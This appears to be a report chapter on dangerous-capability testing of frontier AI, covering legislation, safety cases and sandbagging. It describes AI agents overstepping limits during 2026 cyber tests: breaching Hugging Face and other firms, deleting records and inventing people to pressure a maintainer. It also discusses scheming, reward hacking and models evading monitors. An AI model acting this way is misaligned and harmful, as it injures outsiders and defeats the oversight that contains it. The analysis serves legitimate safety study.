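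Several members of the new Congress want to go beyond testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. Crowell & Moring report that the bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Officials could not enforce the ban without some way to measure these abilities, so even campaigners who see evaluations as a distraction from stopping AI would need them if it became law.

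### Whether weaker duties led to stronger ones

In California, SB 53 replaced a stronger bill that the governor had rejected, so the realistic alternative may have been no law. New York's case is more troubling for defenders of testing. The legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and California's weaker law gave Governor Hochul a model for a version without the ban. She presented the result as a common standard for the leading technology states. A modest standard became the accepted one, as critics of voluntary frameworks had feared.

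Some stronger duties have since returned. Illinois adopted the annual audit that SB 1047 would have required, with a start date two years later. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in November and wants independently verified federal safety standards, with fines for breaking them.

States can keep strengthening their laws only if Congress does not preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, opposed restricting the states, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake", according to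 MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal rules would be stronger than the state laws in several respects, but states could no longer go further, as Illinois did by adding audits.

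Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could add duties as the tests improve. Under the July version, only Congress or the new under secretary could do so. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

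## The 2026 incidents in which tests caused harm

A legal duty to test is a light burden only if the tests harm nobody. In 2026 AI agents attacked real companies and people during cyber tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and Meta reported similar incidents. These incidents are the hardest evidence for defenders of dangerous capability evaluations to answer, because the attacks would not have happened without the tests. The agents were language models connected to tools, and testers had told them to solve hacking exercises. They generally ran without the filters that block cyber misuse in released products, so that testers could see what the models could do.

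### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with its public models.

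Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and that some 1,200 had exchanged messages without permission, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described further damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

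In May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these warning signs could have led to an earlier response.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. There were three such organisations:

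- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
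- An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, a breach that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found nothing else as severe.

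### AISI's own incident

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which makes the difference between the models less striking.

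In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. Eastern Eye reported that AISI also referred itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law.

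### Whether the tests revealed the danger or created it

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the defenders' view, telling The Indian Express that the agents had failed and that AISI had soon noticed and stopped them. AISI said it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use.

Much evidence supports this view. AISI had not seen an AI agent deceive real people this way unprompted, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Although the exercises were meant to test capabilities, they produced some of the best evidence so far on whether a model would misuse them. OpenAI's investigation also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for solving tasks by unintended means, a fault that would have remained if the cyber tests had been cancelled. Each disclosure also helped others, since Anthropic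 began its review only because OpenAI had published.

Critics answer that the damage at Hugging Face and at the organisations Anthropic's models attacked was real, and that containing the agents was the testers' job. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on the day of Anthropic's announcement that this was "turning into something of a pattern". The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* listed liability, disclosure standards and the adequacy of containment among the open questions. Anthropic had explained that testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what a model can do. That is also a reason to secure a test as if the model might succeed at anything it tried.

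Of the three cases, Narayan's description fits only AISI's. AISI stopped its test quickly once it noticed the problem, although the agents had been active for three days by then. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed its part, and Anthropic found its breaches by reading old records. None of the testers had monitoring that could have stopped its agents in time. AISI had decided when models were weaker that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough. OpenAI's disclosure had given it a reason to do so by 25 July.

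Critics could add that testers did not need real victims to learn all this. AISI learned about Mythos 5's deception from attempts that failed, so it would have learned nearly as much if a barrier had blocked each attempt. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra would attack open-source projects, this time in a simulation that put nobody at risk. Anthropic also simulated the circumstances of its worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the reruns, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

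In the simulations, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for the real world. The simulations also came after the accidents, which had shown testers what to look for. Anthropic had never before run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The defenders are therefore right that the incidents taught testers something they had failed to think of, but that does not excuse the poor containment.

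### What outside investigators added

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a set-up error, and it thought they had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

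Anthropic reached the new view by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept going when researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The internal model, whose decision to stop had been a reason for optimism in July, continued its attack in most reruns. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But its first account, written within a week of finding the breaches, was too favourable to its own models, which is a good reason to have someone else investigate.

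METR was the main outside investigator. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported, and published their findings the same day OpenAI published its own. According to OpenAI (2026), the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the damage, and a committee of its board oversaw the review.

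METR has called for much deeper investigations, which would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedy would address the cause. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that such work could take weeks or months, though a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to the deeper kind. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. Preparing the files for METR led Anthropic to find the January breach before METR began its work.

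AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and on 23 October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. METR is well qualified, but it runs dangerous capability evaluations itself and depends on the same companies for access to models. An investigator from outside the field would have less reason to want such testing to continue. Public authorities may provide that independence. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

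### New rules for running tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, reported on 1 September that the tests had restarted under new security rules. Anthropic now runs monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Partners must also meet set requirements before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards.

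The partner rules matter because one company, Irregular, had built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI disclosed a separate breach in another of Irregular's tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to a single fault, fixed it and notified the people affected. The commentary argues that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether their past tests ran on a faulty set-up. A few specialist firms supply tests to several developers, so one firm's mistake can put outsiders at risk through every developer it supplies.

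AISI promised three changes before it would resume the cyber tests it had paused:

- tighter control of internet access, which testers must now justify for each test instead of granting by default;
- monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope;
- test designs that assume a capable model may go beyond its instructions, with checks that the task has a legitimate solution.

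In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. On 1 October AISI announced that it had made the changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing.

The American government kept extending its tests while the companies were repairing theirs. In early August it completed a voluntary scheme for measuring models' hacking ability (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 16 October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices covering what they call control incidents, in which an agent, without being instructed to, compromises the limits that an operator has set on the task or on human oversight.

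The Vanguard USA summarises the practices, which cover five stages from preparation to reporting. Operators should give agents only the access a task needs, and should test their controls before relying on them. They should have a policy for shutting agents down that also applies if the monitoring fails. Before restarting after an incident, they should check that every layer of containment works, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The agencies also ask operators to report near misses to the government and to tell the public what they can, as early as feasible.

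These practices would have applied to the summer's events. For instance, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had a shutdown policy to follow on 27 June. But the practices are voluntary, and they were only partly a response to the incidents. ExecutiveGov notes that they build on a government workshop in May and a recommendation from July 2025.

The researchers Axios cited warned that better security by itself would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and the head of a security firm told PBS that he expected more.

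### What the incidents add to the cost of testing

Defenders have usually listed the drawbacks of an evaluation as staff time, computing power and perhaps a delayed release. The incidents add harm to outsiders, the expense of containment and the evidence testers lose when they have to stop.

The evidence lost while tests were paused is the hardest harm to measure. Anthropic went almost six weeks without cyber tests, and AISI about nine weeks without its riskiest ones. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by about 37% during AISI's pause. AISI published three sets of cyber results in July but none between its incident report in early August and 28 September.

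The pause explains only part of that gap. AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and it had no access to Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had kept that model within the United States. AISI did not have results for Astra from its most demanding test, the Zero Energy network, until December. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's statement that the network took five months to design, build and secure, so the results might have come late even without the incident.

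A pause in testing is much more dangerous if a developer keeps releasing models as normal. In the invented example used for Astra, a test with a sensitivity of 70% reduced the expected loss from 50 to 38. Without the test, a developer that uses safeguards on every model expects to lose 50, which is 12 more than with the test. A developer that releases the model without safeguards, because no test has raised an alarm, expects to lose 100, which is 62 more than with the test.

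Suppose, in the same example, that running the test brings a 10% chance of an incident that causes outsiders a loss of 100. The expected harm is 10, which lowers the test's value from 12 to 2. Containment that costs 3 and lowers the chance of an incident to 1% raises the value to 12 − 3 − 1 = 8. Testing is still worthwhile in this example, but most of its value depends on proper containment.

However, a developer that does not pay for other people's losses gains 12 from the unsecured test and only 9 from the secured one, so it has a reason not to pay for containment. Bad publicity, subpoenas and the risk to the developer's own systems, which OpenAI's agents also entered, partly offset this incentive. Voluntary practices offset it only for developers that follow them. Making testers liable for the damage would give all of them a reason to pay for containment, which would strengthen the case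 for testing.

Containment can also make a test less accurate. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and it now wants controls that keep its tests realistic. If tighter controls lowered the sensitivity in the example from 70% to 60%, the value of the test would fall from 12 to 2.5 before counting any harm to outsiders. A simulated network can still reveal a great deal when a model succeeds, as both Astra models did in December by taking over Zero Energy. The new controls will matter more when a model fails, because testers will have to judge whether it would have succeeded with a real attacker's access.

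## Arguments that a model lacks a capability, and the weaknesses defenders concede

When a model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, its developer usually wants to conclude that the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. This is called an inability argument. If it holds, the developer can release the model without safeguards, because there is no dangerous capability for safeguards to restrict. Anthropic made an argument of this kind in September 2026, when it said that weaknesses in Claude Opus 5.5 limited the model's ability to stand in for scarce weapons experts.

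An inability argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies also write safety cases. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain that a developer can also argue from control, meaning that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or from trustworthiness, meaning that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. They built their template on inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments. They work at GovAI and UK AISI and defend testing, but they acknowledge ways the argument can fail.

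### From failed tests to a conclusion

In their template, Goemans and colleagues break the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk from cyberattacks into narrower claims, until each is specific enough for a test result to support it. They state the assumption that links each broader claim to the narrower ones that replace it. They also list "defeaters", which are ways a claim could turn out to be false.

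| Step | Cyber example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List the routes to harm | The model lets a technical person with no security training attack vital infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The list covers every route that matters |
| Choose stand-in tasks for each route | Capture-the-flag challenges in finding flaws and in exploiting them | A model that fails the tasks could not help with the real attack |
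| Elicit the model's best performance | Better prompts, tools and further training | Testers get at least as much out of the model as an attacker would |
| Observe failure | The model scores below the apprentice's level | The scores contain no serious errors, and the model did not fail on purpose |
| Conclude that the risk is acceptable | The model can be released | Tests of known routes, plus monitoring for new ones, cover all the cyber risk |

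Each route combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target, so there are far too many to test. Goemans and colleagues would test at least the easiest routes, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern on the others. This does not always follow, because a model that helps a professional a lot may be of little use to a novice.

Developers find routes to harm partly by studying past attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, they typically start with the most severe outcomes and can look for precedents such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. But nobody can find a completely new kind of attack this way. For new attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety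 case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. An argument about what a model cannot do therefore depends partly on how its developer would react. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail because harm could spread faster than the developer responds, or because the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

To set a pass mark for the stand-in tasks, testers need to know how well people at each skill level do on them without the model. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, though volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation. They also warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, so outsiders should check the choice.

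How much effort testers put into elicitation should depend on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for a route that only amateurs would take. When the attackers are skilled, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until no accidental failures remain and no known technique seems likely to bring a large gain.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions attach probabilities. If each of the five assumptions in the table independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a developer would have to be about 98% sure of each assumption. If an assumption is false, the tests no longer show that the model is safe, though it may still be.

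Defenders have not claimed that such an argument is enough. AISI called the template a proof of concept and said a full safety case would also need evidence about the organisation, such as its safety culture and staff training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument with the caveat that it might not be "sufficient or sound", even for near-term systems.

The template's conclusion that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities no longer holds for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have taken over simulated company networks, so their developers have to rely on safeguards against cyberattacks. Developers still use inability arguments for higher thresholds, such as novel biological weapons and fully automated AI research.

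### The outside review of DeepMind's argument

Scheming is when a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while in use inside the company.

DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both. If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe, so the argument could hold even if Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to have one of them.

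Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using methods from industries such as aviation. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests, but found problems in both parts.

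They first disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, the people involved had access to an important system, the ordinary checks failed, and nobody had to hide anything. A model with the same access might need only one bad change approved to cause severe harm.

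CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples. DeepMind's argument did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and even the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that description. The reviewers' stronger objection is that DeepMind offered little more than an analogy with human employees to show that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

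The reviewers also criticized DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The difference matters if the tests tend to miss the same models. If each test has a 50% chance of missing a model that has the ability, 11 independent tests would all miss it about one time in 2,000, but three would all miss it one time in eight.

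The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind meaningful support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. They read two others as weak evidence against DeepMind. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use, where it might have more tools, a longer memory or information from other systems.

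### Whether behavioural tests can be enough

Barrett and colleagues also built a counter-argument that applies well beyond this case. They argue that tests of a model's behaviour "cannot on their own provide the level of assurance" that a high-stakes release needs, for several reasons:

- A test shows what a model did, while the safety claim concerns what it is able to do. A model that ignored a configuration file may have understood the situation and chosen not to act.
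- A model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat the tests of stealth, so these tests stop working just when developers need them most.
- A model used inside a company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it.
- Industries such as aviation also rely on formal analysis, operating experience, checks on the design process and independent assessment, whereas DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests.

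The reviewers add that safety engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this standard, because a system that passes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, each resembling real use.

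No developer could meet that standard with any other evidence about today's models either, so it is too high to settle whether a test is useful. But the reviewers' main conclusion doesn't depend on it. When an error could kill many people, a developer should not rely on a single kind of evidence whose parts can all fail for the same reason. Behavioural tests can be the best available evidence of a model's abilities without being enough to justify releasing it.

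The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, which is harsh if the argument was only research. DeepMind had itself listed many of the weaknesses, including that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, that its tests might be too specific, and that a model might underperform on purpose. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither resolved these problems nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

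### How much a failed test rules out

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute support running evaluations but criticize relying on them for safety. They have argued that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because no method shows when testers have drawn out all of its capabilities.

Many defenders accept that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", as *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) puts it. This joint statement of research priorities came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, METR and AISI, as well as from Barnett and Thiergart's institute. In one of its examples, people discovered only after a model's release that it would explain how to build bombs if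 they asked in Morse code. That was a failure of the model's refusals rather than a hidden ability, but it shows how easily testers can miss the right way to ask.

Some defenders reply that a clean result is still evidence, though weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how weak. Suppose one model produces harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts and a safer one does so half as often. If a tester thinks she is equally likely to have either model, and 520 prompts produce no harm, the probability that she has the worse one falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same clean result would lower it to about 7%. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones.

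A skilled attempt to elicit a dangerous ability can provide much stronger evidence than a long list of questions. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. This is a good answer to the claim that failed attempts provide no evidence. But the percentages are invented, and testers would struggle to measure the real ones.

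The other common reply is to add a safety margin, like the buffer Karnofsky proposed. Goemans and colleagues recommend safety margins because outsiders may find better ways to use a model and keep those methods secret. They also concede that a state might have private data on software flaws that it could use to train a model further.

Deciding how large a margin to leave is difficult. Better techniques raised the result on Meta's cyber test from 5% to 100%, so even a threshold set at five times the original score would not have covered the gain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that a model with only some of the skills for a task might learn the rest from instructions in a prompt.

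Safety margins work better against amateurs than against states. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers lose their advantages over attackers if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them. Developers who argue that a model lacks the capability to help skilled attackers therefore also need strong security.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model would usually have to recognise a test before it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It does not by itself make a low score misleading, because the model may still do its best.

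Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. But according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Neither finding shows that a model has sandbagged on its own initiative to get past a real safety test, but developers can no longer assume that models are incapable of doing so.

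Running more tests is a poor way to rule out deliberate failure. Kaur points out that if a model uses the same strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, its results are not independent. If that strategy is to fail, the model will fail later tests for the same reason it failed the first.

Goemans and colleagues propose training the model further to imitate many examples of people solving the dangerous task. They argue that a scheming model could not resist this training unless its abilities had jumped suddenly, which developers might notice by tracking how scores rise across successive models. They admit that the training could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as examples that don't suit the way the model solves problems.

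Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for skills humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws, but no one can supply examples of an attack that humans have not thought of. So the reply is reasonably strong for tests of whether a model can match human experts, but weak for abilities beyond theirs. The method also helps only if developers use it, and Barrett and colleagues found no measures against sandbagging in DeepMind's argument.

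Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less important when the danger is misuse. A model that hides an ability from testers might also hide it from a criminal, although it might behave differently with each. Sandbagging matters most for arguments like DeepMind's, in which the model itself is the threat.

### Threats and routes that nobody tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. Bengio and the other experts who wrote it are neither simply critics nor defenders of testing. The report attributes the gap partly to models having so many uses that testers can't anticipate every way they could fail. Goemans and colleagues concede the point for cyberattacks and add that governments keep some attack methods secret. They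 recommend that developers work with national security agencies, which can check for threats that the public doesn't know about.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think developers might eventually list every route that human attackers could find. They see no way to list every route for an autonomous model, which might notice some that no human has considered.

Testers can also identify the right threat but choose the wrong task to test for it. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the stand-in task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a model can reach the same result another way, its failure at the task is little evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. For example, an early Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers in AISI's industrial simulation, so testers learned little about what it could do to the equipment if an attacker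 had already got it past those computers.

Test format can also affect results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that researchers could not predict the size of the gap from one format alone. The study covers safety benchmarks rather than dangerous capabilities, but an inability argument that relies on a single format has the same problem.

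Defenders have two good partial replies. Developers can test the stand-in tasks, for example by checking whether people who do well on them also do well at realistic work. They can also make predictions and see whether they come true, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one method. Researchers take the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They count the misbehaviour, forecast how often users will encounter it, and compare the forecast with what happens after release.

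This approach reduces the need for testers to imagine every situation, but it measures a model's usual behavior rather than the worst it can do. It is also hardest to apply to models that use tools, which are the most relevant to cyberattacks. Earlier conversations may not include a rare attacker with a new method.

Monitoring after release remains the main reply to threats that nobody foresaw. It is sound for a model that runs on its developer's own computers and for harms that build up slowly enough to stop, but it offers little protection against a sudden catastrophe or misuse of a model that anyone can download.

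### Predicting the next model

Safety frameworks often use tests of today's model to decide whether training a stronger one is safe. Developers look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and rely on a buffer to give early warning. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict this buffer with confidence.

Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways a precursor skill could fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The gap between the two might be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both between one test and the next. A single improvement might produce both at once. Or the model might acquire the dangerous skill without needing the precursor. A better algorithm could also close the gap without more training compute, so developers would have to track more than the size of their training runs.

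Defenders reply that developers can test more often and leave a larger buffer. This reply is strong for misuse, because a developer whose forecast is wrong can still test the finished model and withhold it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, provided the tests are thorough and nobody steals the model. The reply is much weaker if the danger comes from the model itself, which could cause harm during training or inside the company before those tests.

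DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the immediate successors of the models it tested, within four months. Setting a time limit is better than leaving the period open, but Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not said which test results or changes to the model would end it sooner. They also noted that developers are working to improve situational awareness, planning and creativity because these make models more useful. The argument depends partly on models lacking these abilities.

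### Who has to justify the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require any developer that relies on evaluations to publish and justify its assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate or a test showed unacceptable danger.

Publishing the assumptions would be a modest demand, and it would have given the DeepMind reviewers much of what they had to work out for themselves, such as which system the argument covered and what the tests were meant to show. Stopping development is a far larger demand. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous models, so a strict version of their rule would probably halt development of the most capable ones. People who want a pause may welcome that, but few developers would accept it.

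Anthropic accepted a milder version of this burden when it added protections to Claude Opus 4. If failing to meet it meant a halt, a developer would have far more reason to accept its own justifications, so someone else would have to judge them.

Outside review takes time, however. The review of DeepMind's argument took three months, and the argument was meant to hold for about four. Reviewers could work faster if they had full access from the start, but that access still depends largely on the company's cooperation.

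Defenders also propose combining tests with other evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses DeepMind's inability argument in an example safety case that relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. It finds that many objections that would defeat an inability argument alone only weaken the combined case, and that there are strong reasons to remove the inability argument entirely.

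Combining evidence is the best of the replies, but it is weaker if tests and safeguards tend to fail together. If tests miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time and safeguards fail 10% of the time, both fail 3% of the time when the failures are independent. If safeguards fail only when tests do, because a model that can fool a test can also fool a monitor, both fail 10% of the time. Combining tests and safeguards therefore works better against human misuse than against a deceptive model.

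The table sets out the conceded weaknesses with the replies and how well they work.

| Weakness | Who concedes it | Defenders' reply | How well the reply works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests set no upper bound on ability | Contributors to *The Singapore Consensus* | Treat a clean result as weak evidence | Well for common harms, poorly for rare ones |
| Elicitation may be incomplete | Goemans and colleagues | Match the attacker's effort and leave a safety margin | Well against amateurs, poorly against states |
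| Models may recognise tests and sandbag | Google DeepMind, Goemans and colleagues | Train the model on examples of success | Fairly well for skills that humans can demonstrate |
| Some threats go untested | Goemans and colleagues | Monitor after release and revise the safety case | Well for slow harms from models the developer hosts |
| Stand-in tasks may miss other routes | Google DeepMind, Goemans and colleagues | Check the tasks against realistic work and combine them with other evidence | Partly, since nobody can list every route |
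| Tests predict future models poorly | Anthropic | Test more often, leave a buffer and set an expiry date | Well for misuse after release, poorly for dangers during training |
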